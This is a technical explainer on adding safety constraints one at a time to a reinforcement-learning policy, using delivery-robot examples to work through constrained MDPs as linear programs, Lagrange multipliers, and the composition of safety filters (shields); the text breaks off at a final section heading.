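# Adding safety constraints one at a time to a learned policy without losing optimality

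## What it means to add a safety constraint and stay optimal

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error: the machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state the machine can be in. A safety constraint is a requirement that the policy must meet even when doing so lowers the reward, such as staying out of a certain area. Designers can build constraints into the training from the start, but many requirements emerge only after the policy already does its job well. Designers then have to add these requirements one at a time, and they want the best policy that meets them all.

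A trained policy may need a new constraint because its surroundings have changed. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has learned to open a drawer and now has a wine glass beside it. None of its training demonstrations contained the glass, and retraining for every such object is impractical. The rules may also change. In June 2026 the city commission of Coral Gables, Florida, approved rules for food-delivery robots that were already using its sidewalks. The robots may go no faster than 7 mph, must always give way to pedestrians, and may not stand still for more than 30 minutes except while picking up or handing over an order (Infobae, *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery*, 2026). The operator has six months to adapt. In other cases, the policy breaks a requirement that was there all along. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints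 in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a drone policy that hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights through narrow mazes. Adding a corrective layer on top of the same network weights prevented all the observed contacts.

### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. For a sidewalk robot with one order to deliver, the states are street corners and the actions are moves to a neighboring corner. Every move succeeds, and the only reward is 100 for the move that reaches the customer.

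The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma per step:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀ is the reward of the first move, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full on the first move, at 90% on the second, and at 81% on the third. Suppose three routes lead from the depot to the customer. The robot can cross a plaza (three moves), follow Main Street (four moves), or go to the corner of the plaza and then take an alley around it (five moves in all). Their values are 81, 72.9 and 65.6, so a well-trained policy crosses the plaza.

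### The kinds of requirement that arrive later

An avoidance constraint says that the system must never reach certain states. If the city closes the plaza to robots, every corner inside it becomes such a state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. The Coral Gables speed cap fits this form if the state includes the robot's speed. The 30-minute rule also fits, but only if the state includes a timer as well. Without one, a policy gives the same action after one minute of waiting as after 29. So the designer may have to enlarge the model to express a new constraint before changing the policy.

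A budget constraint limits the expected total of some cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give each cost its own limit and count a policy as feasible if it meets all of them. Suppose that crossing the plaza makes two pedestrians step aside on average, that taking Main Street makes half a pedestrian do so, and that the city tolerates an average of one per delivery. (Costs are not discounted here, to keep the sums simple.) The best policy now chooses at random at the depot, crossing the plaza on an average of one delivery in three. Its average cost is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit, and its value is 27 + 48.6 = 75.6. The definition of a policy has to include probabilities to allow such a choice. Because the budget limits only the average, it guarantees little about any one delivery, and the one delivery in three that crosses the plaza still displaces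 about two people. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that its own safety guarantee covers expected cost and not the cost of every run. A stricter constraint requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list it among seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

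A probability limit caps the chance of ever reaching a bad state, for example at one delivery in a thousand for rolling into the roadway. A budget caps the expected number of time steps the robot spends in the road. The chance of ever being in the road is at most that expected number, so meeting a budget of 0.001 steps guarantees meeting the limit. Meeting the limit does not guarantee meeting the budget. A robot that strays into the road once in 2,000 deliveries and stays there for ten steps meets the limit, but its expected number of steps in the road is 0.005, five times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same one-way implication for runs of fixed length. The implication is exact without discounting, and with discounting it holds up to an error that vanishes as gamma approaches 1. Replacing the limit with the budget therefore keeps the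 robot safe but may rule out good policies that meet the limit.

Some requirements have a rank but no limit. If quietness ranks above the task, the designer first finds the quietest policies and then picks the most valuable of them. If it ranks below, the designer uses quietness only to break ties among the most valuable policies. In the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, the order of operations sets the rank. They first pull an arm's motion toward keeping a full cup upright, then move the result to the nearest motion that avoids collisions, so collision avoidance takes precedence.

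### Three meanings of "without losing optimality"

Suppose the plaza closes. What would it mean to add this constraint without losing optimality?

No method can keep the policy optimal here in the sense of preserving the robot's original value of 81, because the new constraint forbids the only route with that value.

Staying optimal could mean that the robot reaches the joint optimum, the highest value of any policy that meets all the constraints at once. Here that is 72.9, which the robot gets by taking Main Street. It could also mean that the robot comes within a stated tolerance of the joint optimum. The alley route has a value of 65.6, which is 7.3 short, so it would qualify with a tolerance of 10 but not with a tolerance of 5.

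The joint optimum is the usual standard. Achiam and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues both define the optimal policy of a constrained problem as the best one in the feasible set. This standard is fairer to the method than measuring against the original value, which combines two kinds of loss. The rule makes the drop from 81 to 72.9 unavoidable for every method, but a further drop from 72.9 to 65.6 is avoidable.

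Training rarely lands exactly on an optimum, so guarantees allow a tolerance, ε. Oh and colleagues place a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones, between the policy and the world. They prove that if the filter intervenes only when it must, any policy within ε of the best in the filtered world is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter. They describe this as safety that does not degrade performance in the long run of training. This is true relative to the best safe policy, but it does not mean that the robot keeps its 81.

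### Two elementary facts

Each new constraint can only remove policies from the permitted set, so the joint optimum stays the same or falls as constraints accumulate. The order in which constraints are added doesn't affect the final optimum, because the same policies satisfy the full set either way.

Adding a constraint cannot raise the return of the best policy, but it can raise the return of the policy that training finds, which may not be the best one. On one benchmark task, which rewards a simulated car for driving fast around a circle inside a walled square, Oh and colleagues obtained a significantly higher return with one of their filters than with the same learning algorithm and no filter. If the measured return goes up after someone adds a constraint, with the reward unchanged, the earlier policy was not optimal.

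*An optimal policy that already meets the new constraint remains optimal.* The policy is still allowed and its value has not changed, and by the first fact no policy in the smaller set can beat the old optimum. The same argument applies to near-optimal policies. If a policy meets the new constraint and was within 5 of the old optimum, it is within 5 of the new one, because adding a constraint cannot improve the optimum.

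A designer can add a constraint and keep the original value if and only if some optimal policy already meets the constraint. If one does, it keeps its value. Conversely, any policy that meets the constraint and has the original value was already optimal. The Coral Gables debate raised a similar question. Infobae reports that the vice mayor first wanted a cap of 6 mph, while the company considered 8 mph necessary for efficient operation. If the company was right, a cap of 10 mph would have been slack, meaning that the best policy meets it with room to spare, and no value would have been lost. The cap of 7 mph would then be binding, meaning that it limits the best policy.

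Each rule can be met by some optimal policy even when no optimal policy meets all of them. If a covered arcade also leads to the customer in three moves, closing only the plaza does not lower the optimal return, although a policy trained to cross the plaza has to change. Closing only the arcade does not lower it either, but closing both lowers it by 8.1. Evaluating each closure separately would miss this loss.

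### What a scheme carries from one step to the next

A one-at-a-time scheme adds constraints in sequence, changing the current policy or the current problem at each step. Its result can depend on the order of the constraints, even though the joint optimum does not. The result also depends heavily on what the scheme keeps between steps.

At minimum, it can keep only the policy. In the plaza example, someone might then repair the robot's policy only where it breaks the new rule. The policy would still send the robot from the depot toward the plaza, and at the plaza's corner the repair would replace the forbidden move with the alley. The robot would arrive safely after five moves, with a value of 65.6 instead of the 72.9 it could have had. The mistake is the move at the depot, one move before the constraint applies, and nothing in the repaired state shows that this earlier move should change.

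Real policies show the same loss. On a simulated shelf task with obstacles that were absent from training, Bhattacharya and colleagues first tried moving each proposed motion to the nearest safe one. The arm finished the task without a collision in 55% of trials. The nearest safe motion is often one that the policy would rarely produce, and it may clear the wine glass but miss the drawer handle. Their own method adds random noise to that motion and runs the policy again, repeating until the policy itself produces a safe motion. This raised the success rate to 81%. Both methods carry forward only the policy, but the second does better because this policy is a probability distribution that contains several ways of doing the task. If the path to the left of a glass is blocked, the distribution may still include passing it on the right. Nobody computed the joint optimum for the shelf, so we don't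 know how much of the remaining 19% the obstacles made unavoidable.

Retraining the network on each new requirement can also cause a different problem, because it can overwrite behavior that earlier requirements depended on. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, observed this in small grid worlds when they adapted a safe policy to a changed environment. Penalizing large changes to the weights did not reliably prevent it. Their method keeps a certified region along with the policy. The region gives an interval for every network weight, and any policy whose weights fall inside the intervals picks a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. After each training step, they clip the weights back into the region. This preserves the old requirement but may sacrifice optimality, because the region covers only what the certification method can prove safe around the old weights,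 and the best policy can lie outside it.

A scheme can instead keep the set of allowed actions in each state. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do this for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They compute the allowed actions for each possible obstacle in advance, keep the actions allowed for every obstacle in view, and then delete those that lead to dead ends. Each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, and recomputing everything was up to five times slower. A set of allowed actions preserves every safe option, including Main Street, but does not rank them.

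For budget constraints, a scheme can keep the multipliers, which are the weights on each cost in a combined objective. At the optimum, a multiplier equals the value gained for each unit the budget is relaxed. In the pedestrian example it is 5.4, because moving trips from Main Street to the plaza gains 8.1 in value for 1.5 more pedestrians. But a multiplier can become wrong when the available options change. If the plaza then closes, Main Street stays under the budget, so the correct multiplier drops to zero.

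Alternatively, the scheme can keep the model, the rewards and the list of constraints, then add each new constraint to the list and solve the whole problem again. Linear programming does this exactly for finite models with known probabilities. Every step then ends at the joint optimum, regardless of the order in which the constraints were added. A planner works this way, which makes it better suited to adding constraints than a network that stores only the answer. For the depot, the trained network stores "toward the plaza". Main Street's value of 72.9 may have mattered during training, but the finished policy does not contain it, while the planner can recalculate it from the map.

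The advantage has limits. If a planner's model of the environment is wrong, the policy it finds is optimal for the model but may not be for the real environment. Achiam and colleagues also note that exact solutions are infeasible for large or continuous problems, which are the ones people use networks for. Designers can also train a network to store more than one answer. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a learned safety filter that takes the constraint as an input. The filter kept the system safe about as often as one trained for a single fixed set of failures, provided that its training had covered a wide range of constraints. When the range was narrow, it failed to generalize.

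## Working out what one more constraint costs

Before changing the policy, a designer who has kept the model can calculate how much a new constraint would lower the joint optimum. The optimum with the constraint and the optimum without it both need to be exact, because two training runs can easily differ by more than the constraint lowers the optimum. For budget constraints, the designer can get both values from a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities.

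### The constrained problem as a linear program

The obvious variables are the policy's action probabilities, but the value is not linear in them. If a robot turns left at one corner with probability p and left at the next with probability q, it makes both turns with probability p × q, and longer trips multiply more of these terms. The way around this is to use the share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, defines this occupancy measure as

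ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the last factor is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. With γ = 0.9, the delivery robot's first move has a weight of 0.1, its second 0.09 and its third 0.081. If the robot crosses the plaza, the third move earns the reward of 100, so the value is 0.081 × 100 divided by 0.1, which is 81 as before. The remaining weight falls on the time after the delivery, when the robot earns nothing.

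The value and the expected costs are now weighted sums of the occupancies, and the constrained MDP becomes

maximize Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′) for every state s

Σ ν(s, a) cₖ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ dₖ for every budget k

ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s, cₖ is the k-th cost (discounted like the reward) and dₖ is its budget. The equations for the states are flow equations, which require the time spent in a state to match the time that flows into it. If the robot heads for the plaza on one delivery in three, that action at the depot has an occupancy of 0.033, and the corner of the plaza receives 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.03. Without these equations, the best solution would put all the weight on the last, rewarded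 move and none on the moves that lead to it.

The designer recovers the policy by dividing each occupancy by the total for its state: π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σ ν(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard result that an optimal occupancy measure yields an optimal policy in this way.

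A new budget adds one row to the program and doesn't change the flow equations. In *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) use this property for problems with infinitely many budgets, such as a pollution limit at every point a ship might pass. They add rows one at a time and solve the program again after each.

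The program needs the transition probabilities, which designers often have to estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the estimated program may have no feasible policy even when the real problem has one. They therefore let the solver choose any transition probabilities within a confidence interval around the estimates. This makes the program feasible with high probability, but the solver picks favorable probabilities, so the computed optimum tends to be too high. Bai and colleagues instead tighten each budget by a small margin, so that sampling error does not push the real cost over the limit.

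### Three routes and two budgets

Suppose a robot chooses one of three routes for each delivery. Route A crosses a crowded market and has a reward of 10. Route B passes a hospital and has a reward of 8. Route C avoids both and has a reward of 4. The first cost counts market crossings and the second counts hospital passes, so A has costs (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0, 0). The city wants the robot to cross the market on at most half of its deliveries and to pass the hospital on at most a fifth.

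Each delivery involves a single decision, so discounting plays no part and the occupancies are just the shares of deliveries, a, b and c, that take each route:

maximize 10a + 8b + 4c

subject to a + b + c = 1, a ≤ 0.5, b ≤ 0.2, and a, b, c ≥ 0

| Budgets in force | Shares of A, B, C | Value | Multipliers (market, hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0, 0 |
| Market only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 9 | 2, 0 |
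| Hospital only | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0, 0 |
| Both | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 7.8 | 6, 4 |

With no budgets, the robot always takes A. The market budget moves half the deliveries to B, where each earns 2 less, so the value falls by 1. The hospital budget alone changes nothing, because a robot that always takes A never passes the hospital. But once the market budget has moved half the deliveries to B, the hospital budget allows only a fifth of all deliveries to stay there. The other 30% have to move from B to C, where each earns 4 less than on B, so the value falls by another 1.2.

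### How much randomness the budgets call for

The jointly optimal policy, with a value of 7.8, varies its route from one delivery to the next. A deterministic policy takes the same route every time, and the only one within both budgets takes C, for a value of 4. Nearly half of the joint optimum's value therefore comes from varying the route.

With K budgets, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than rows. This program has one flow equation per state and one row per budget, so such a solution has at most K more positive occupancies than there are states. Each state the policy visits needs at least one of them for the action taken there, which leaves at most K for additional actions. The three-route problem has one state and two budgets, and its solution uses all three routes. *Constrained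 Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the discounted version of this result, even for countably many states, showing that with M constraints some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a nonrandomized one.

The designer can also treat the optimum as a random choice, made once at the start, among K + 1 deterministic policies. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) restates the result that these policies can be chosen so that each differs from the next in a single state. So a large trained policy with one new budget may need to randomize in only one state, although the budget may also change which actions it takes elsewhere.

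In Rawat's example, a factory chooses each day how much to produce and whether to use cheap dirty energy or expensive clean energy. The program has 18 states and 8 actions, so it has 144 variables. Capping carbon emissions at 30% of the unconstrained optimum's level lowered the best return from 273.0 to 186.4, and the optimal policy randomized between the two kinds of energy in exactly one state. In a smaller problem, an engine has either low or high mileage, and replacements may take up at most 20% of the discounted time. The best deterministic policy within that limit never replaces the engine and returns 3.4545, but replacing a high-mileage engine with probability 0.4074 returns 4.6727.

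When deliveries repeat, the robot doesn't have to choose at random. In every ten deliveries, it can take A five times, B twice and C three times, which uses up both budgets exactly and earns 7.8 on average. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that such a round-robin policy is optimal for long-run averages with a single constraint.

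If the limit has to hold on each delivery, a fixed schedule doesn't help. A and B are both ruled out, and the best value is 4. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which studies how many measurements to take before making a prediction, calls the difference between an average budget and a hard one the randomization gap. In the three-route problem this gap is 3.8, larger than the loss of 2.2 from the two average budgets, so whether a limit applies on average or every time can matter more than the number it sets.

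### Multipliers as prices

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions give bounds on the first. The dual of the constrained MDP has one variable v(s) for each flow equation and one multiplier λₖ for each budget:

minimize Σ μ(s) v(s) + Σ λₖ dₖ

subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ λₖ cₖ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a

λₖ ≥ 0 for every budget k

Suppose the city abolishes the budgets and charges λₖ per unit of cost k, but refunds the charges on the budgeted amount. Then v(s) is the most that the robot can earn from state s after paying the charges, and Σ λₖ dₖ is the refund. A policy that stays within the budgets pays no more than its refund, so its original value can't exceed the best total under the charges. Any nonnegative multipliers therefore give an upper bound on the joint optimum, and the dual finds the lowest such bound. For a finite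 program with a feasible policy, the lowest bound equals the joint optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) also notes the upper bound, and proves that the equality holds for continuous states and actions if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly.

With charges of 6 for the market and 4 for the hospital, A earns 10 − 6 = 4, B earns 8 − 4 = 4, and C earns 4. The refund is 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8. The total is 4 + 3.8 = 7.8, so no policy within the budgets can beat the mix in the table.

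All three routes earn the same after the charges, as they must if an optimal policy uses all three, so the multipliers don't determine the mix. A robot that always takes A does equally well under the charges but breaks the market budget. With the market budget alone, a charge just under 2 makes A the best route on every delivery, and a charge just over 2 makes B the best. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* describes the general pattern, in which the dual objective is piecewise linear with kinks at the multipliers where the best policy switches. The optimum is often at such a kink, which complicates methods that train a policy with multipliers.

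A multiplier is also called a shadow price because it measures the gain from relaxing a budget. If the hospital budget rises from 0.20 to 0.21, one delivery in a hundred moves from C to B, and the value rises by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. *CLAUSE* (2025) interprets multipliers the same way for an AI agent that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, with budgets for tokens, search steps and the size of the graph it explores. The multiplier on tokens is the accuracy gained per additional token. A designer can use the multipliers to decide which limit is most worth renegotiating.

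A multiplier is reliable only near the current budgets. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls it a first-order prediction, accurate only for small enough changes. In the three-route problem, relaxing the hospital budget gains 4 per unit until the budget reaches 0.5, when no deliveries are left on C and relaxing it further gains nothing. If the designer instead starts with the market budget in force and a loose hospital budget of, say, 0.9, the hospital multiplier is zero. It stays at zero as the budget tightens to 0.5, then jumps to 4. The zero was correct at 0.9, but it did not predict the loss of 1.2 from tightening the budget to 0.2.

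The errors have a known direction. Paternain and colleagues prove that the optimum is a concave function of the budgets, so each further unit of tightening lowers it by at least as much as the one before. Their proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different sets of budgets. The average is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose constraint costs and value are the averages of the original two. That policy meets the averaged budgets, so the best policy for those budgets is at least as good. The current Lagrange multiplier times a planned change in budget is therefore a lower bound on the loss from tightening and an upper bound on the gain from relaxing.

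The approximation works well in some problems. In Rawat's factory problem, the multiplier is 1.20 per ton of carbon dioxide. The emissions budget reduced discounted emissions by about 73 tons, so the multiplier implies that removing the budget would gain at most 87.8. The actual gain is 86.6. The factory and three-route problems differ in the distance between kinks, and one multiplier isn't enough to locate the next kink. An estimated multiplier can also be wrong before any extrapolation. In the factory problem, a learning algorithm without access to the exact solution settled on 1.40.

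### Why separate losses do not add up

As with the plaza and the arcade, evaluating the two budgets separately misses part of the loss, giving a total of 1 when the actual loss is 2.2. Adding the market budget first gives losses of 1 and then 1.2, while adding the hospital budget first gives 0 and then 2.2, so the hospital budget adds either 0 or 1.2 depending on the order. The extra loss arises because route B is the best substitute for A. A limit on A sends deliveries to B, and the limit on B then takes away that substitute.

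Adding the hospital budget also raises the value of an extra market crossing from 2 to 6, even though the market budget hasn't changed. The value rises because the extra crossing now replaces a trip on C instead of a trip on B. A designer who used the old value to negotiate with the city would undervalue the crossing by two-thirds.

By contrast, when two constraints forbid the same thing, their combined loss is smaller than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose the hospital budget is replaced with a noise rule that, like the market budget, limits the robot to crossing the market on half of its deliveries. Each rule alone lowers the value from 10 to 9, and so do both together. Adding the separate losses gives 2, but the actual loss is 1 because the second rule lowers the value no further. If the noise rule allowed crossings on 60% of deliveries, it would lower the value by 0.8 on its own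 and still by nothing once the market budget was in place.

Overlap also makes the multipliers ambiguous. With two identical limits of 0.5, any two nonnegative multipliers that add up to 2 solve the dual. Even if the noise rule's multiplier is 2, relaxing that rule alone gains nothing, rather than 2 per unit, because the market budget still stops the extra crossings. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) analyzes a similar overlap in a network where each sensor has a transmission budget and the whole network has another. If the sensors' budgets add up to less than the network's, meeting them guarantees meeting the network's budget, so its multiplier is zero at the optimum. The network's budget is still needed because it may start to bind if someone later raises the sensors' budgets.

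So a designer can't find the total loss by measuring the loss from each constraint alone and adding the results. The sum can be too low, as with the market and the hospital, or too high, as with the market and the noise rule. Finding the total loss requires solving the program with the full list of constraints. Finding the loss from the next constraint requires solving it with the constraints already in force, then again with the new one added. Neither calculation shows which constraint to add or drop first when there are many, and this is a problem for greedy selection.

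### Restarting from the old solution

When a constraint is added, the old dual solution can serve as a starting point for solving the program again. Suppose the market budget is in force, with v = 8 and a market multiplier of 2, and the city adds the hospital budget. If the new row has a multiplier of zero, it changes neither the dual's inequalities nor its objective. The old solution is therefore feasible for the new dual, and its value of 9 is an upper bound on the new optimum.

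If the old policy already meets the new budget, it remains optimal. *The OPTLP Procedure*, SAS's documentation for a commercial solver, illustrates this with a diet problem. The optimal diet contains 532.9 units of sodium, and the user adds a limit of 550. The solver restarts from the old solution, needs no further iterations and gives the new limit a multiplier of zero.

Here the old policy sends half the deliveries past the hospital, which exceeds the new budget by 0.3. The dual simplex method suits this situation. It starts from a solution that is valid for the dual but breaks a row of the original program, and repairs the row while keeping the dual solution valid. In the three-route problem it works as follows:

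1. Raise the hospital charge from 0 to t. Routes A and B are both in use, so they must go on earning the same after charges. B now earns 8 − t, and the market charge has to rise to 2 + t so that A earns 8 − t too.
2. The bound becomes (8 − t) + 0.5(2 + t) + 0.2t = 9 − 0.3t. It falls by 0.3 per unit of t, which is the amount by which the old policy exceeds the new budget.
3. At t = 4, A and B earn 4 after charges, the same as C. Raising t further would make C the best route, so the method stops and brings C into use.

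The charges are now 6 and 4, the bound is 7.8, and the shares that fit all the rows are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The repair took one pivot, which is an exchange of one variable for another. The textbook section *Adding New Variables or Constraints* works through another small program that also needs only one pivot after a new inequality is added, but a large program may need many.

The intermediate bounds are useful even if the designer stops early. At t = 2 the bound is 8.4, so the new budget lowers the optimal value by at least 0.6. The designer can also use the bounds to judge a quick repair, such as sending every hospital delivery by route C, which has a value of 7. The old dual solution shows that this repair is within 2 of the joint optimum, and the final one shows that it is exactly 0.8 short. If the tolerance were 2, the designer could have accepted the repair without solving again.

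In November 2026 OpenAI released two results on how long linear programs take to solve in the worst case. The first is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. It improves the worst-case guarantee for solving a constrained MDP exactly. The second is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomially many edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. The disproof rules out a polynomial guarantee for simplex methods that only move along edges from corner to corner. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, discuss both results. Huiberts considers the disproof's practical relevance limited, because real solvers perturb the numbers slightly, and a simplex method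 that perturbs the bounds provably runs in polynomial time. Neither result changes the joint optimum or the multipliers.

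## Adding a state that must never be reached

An avoidance constraint has no budget to relax. In the linear program, closing the plaza sets the occupancy of every plaza state to zero, so a designer with a complete model can add the constraint and solve again. A common alternative is a safety filter, which replaces the policy's unsafe actions. To compute a filter, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are or what rewards they bring. The filter works with any policy, including a trained network, without changing the policy itself.

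### The largest safe set

A filter that only blocks moves into forbidden states acts too late. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one meter from a wall, which is safe when parked and lethal at high speed. Suppose a delivery robot approaches a barrier at up to 3 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. At speed 3 and 3 cells from the barrier, it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. It can slow only to 2, which leaves it 1 cell away, so its next move, of at least 1 cell, takes it into the barrier.

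The filter therefore needs the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Oh and colleagues write Ω* for this set and define the safe actions in a state s as

A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state after taking a in s lies in Ω* }

They prove that a policy never fails if it starts in Ω* and takes only safe actions, and that if it takes an unsafe action in some state, it has a positive probability of failing from there. Under this test, an action that leaves Ω* once in a million tries is as unsafe as one that always leaves it, so the test is too strict for a requirement that tolerates a small chance of failure.

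A filter is maximally permissive if it allows every safe action. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) recalls that the only such filter is the union of all sound filters, which allows an action whenever any sound filter does. The paper calls filters "shields", as is usual for discrete models. The union is safe because, whatever state an allowed action leads to, at least one sound filter still has a safe way to continue.

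Corsi and colleagues point out that other kinds of requirement lack this property. If the robot must eventually deliver its order, it can wait one step, two steps, or a thousand before driving, and each of these plans meets the requirement. A filter that allowed everything these plans allow would let the robot wait at every step, so it might never deliver.

### Computing the filter by elimination

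For a model with finitely many states, a standard algorithm finds the largest safe set and the maximally permissive filter together:

1. Let S be the set of all states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside S.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow the actions whose possible next states all lie in S.

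In the barrier example, the first round removes speed 2 at distance 1 and speed 3 at distances 1 and 2, because even the hardest braking ends in a collision on the next move. The second round removes speed 3 at distance 3, where the hardest braking leads to a state the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so the robot is safe at speed 3 only if it is at least 4 cells away, and at speed 2 only if at least 2 cells away. At speed 2 and distance 4, the filter allows it to brake or keep its speed and blocks only acceleration.

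The algorithm stops because every round but the last removes at least one state. It never removes a state from which the robot could avoid failure forever, because such a state always has an action that leads only to other such states. When the algorithm stops, each remaining state has an action that keeps the robot inside S, so S is the largest safe set.

### Two sound filters can leave no action

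Computing a separate filter for a second avoidance constraint and running it alongside the first filter can go wrong. Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a system of seven states, a to g. The version below keeps their conflict at state e but turns the states into places on a delivery route.

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| a, depot | b, c |
| b, corner | c, d |
| c, Main Street | a, or stay at c |
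| d, start of a one-way lane | e |
| e, end of the lane | f, g |
| f, loading yard | a |
| g, tram stop | a |

The city closes the tram stop. The filter for this rule blocks only the move from e to g, because a robot in the lane can still leave through the yard. Later the city also closes the yard. The filter for that rule blocks only the move from e to f, because under that rule alone the robot can still leave past the tram stop. Each filter is sound and maximally permissive for its own rule, but with both in force, a robot that reaches the end of the lane has no permitted move.

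Running the filters in series makes the robot break a rule. If the robot proposes the yard, the tram-stop filter accepts the move and the yard filter then replaces it with the tram stop. If the robot proposes the tram stop, the tram-stop filter changes the move to the yard, and the yard filter changes it back. Reversing the filters sends the robot into the yard instead, so their order determines which rule it breaks.

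Brorholt and colleagues combine two filters only if they share an allowed action in every state. Checking the states that count as safe under both filters is enough, because a shared action leads only to other such states. In the delivery example, the test fails at only one state, but that state makes others unsafe too.

### Intersecting the filters and removing dead ends

Corsi and colleagues give an exact remedy:

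1. In every state that lies in both safe sets, keep only the actions that both filters allow.
2. Remove every state that has no action left, along with every action that could lead to it.
3. Repeat step 2 until every remaining state has an action.

In the delivery example, the intersection excludes f and g, which leaves e without a move. Removing e takes away the only move from d, so d must be removed too. The final filter covers a, b and c and blocks one move, from the corner b into the lane at d. The robot can still move from b to Main Street, but it has to turn away from the lane two moves before e, where the rules conflict.

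Corsi and colleagues' main theorem shows that the result is exact. For two rules G and H, a filter that never runs out of actions enforces both if and only if it allows nothing outside the intersection of the two maximally permissive filters. A filter inside the intersection allows only actions that are safe under both G and H, so it enforces both. Conversely, a filter that enforces both rules lies inside the maximally permissive filter for G, because that filter contains every filter that enforces G. The same holds for H, so the filter lies in the intersection.

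The maximally permissive filter for both rules is therefore the largest filter inside the intersection that always leaves at least one action. Repeated removal finds this filter because it discards an action only when that action could lead to a dead end. The elimination algorithm finds the largest safe set for the same reason.

The order of the rules then makes no difference. When a third rule arrives, the designer can treat G and H as a single rule, intersect their joint filter with the new one, and remove dead ends again. Every step ends with the maximally permissive filter for all the rules so far, and since only one such filter exists, any other order leads to the same place. (If the removal reaches the robot's starting state, no policy can meet all the rules.)

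The argument holds only if both original filters are maximally permissive. Suppose two detours lead around a construction site and both are safe under both rules. If one rule's filter allows only the left detour and the other's allows only the right, each filter is sound, but their intersection is empty. Removing dead ends cannot restore an action that an overly restrictive filter has already discarded.

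Adding rules one at a time can even be faster than adding them all at once. Cano and colleagues consider limits on a vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Rules like these need a larger state because, for example, an acceleration limit depends on three consecutive positions. The filter has to store two of them, and the move it is checking supplies the third. Cano and colleagues solve for the position limit first, add the speed limit by checking only the combinations that survived, then do the same for acceleration and jerk. They prove that this gives the same maximally permissive filter as solving for all the limits together.

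For one simulated car on a grid, the level-by-level method took 19.1 seconds and the direct method took 48.1. On a larger grid, the level-by-level method took 24.3 seconds, and the direct method had not finished after 60 seconds. In both cases, the lower levels had eliminated about 90% of the candidates. In a case where they eliminated none, the level-by-level method was slightly slower, at 3.9 seconds against 3.7.

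### Obstacles that come into view as the robot moves

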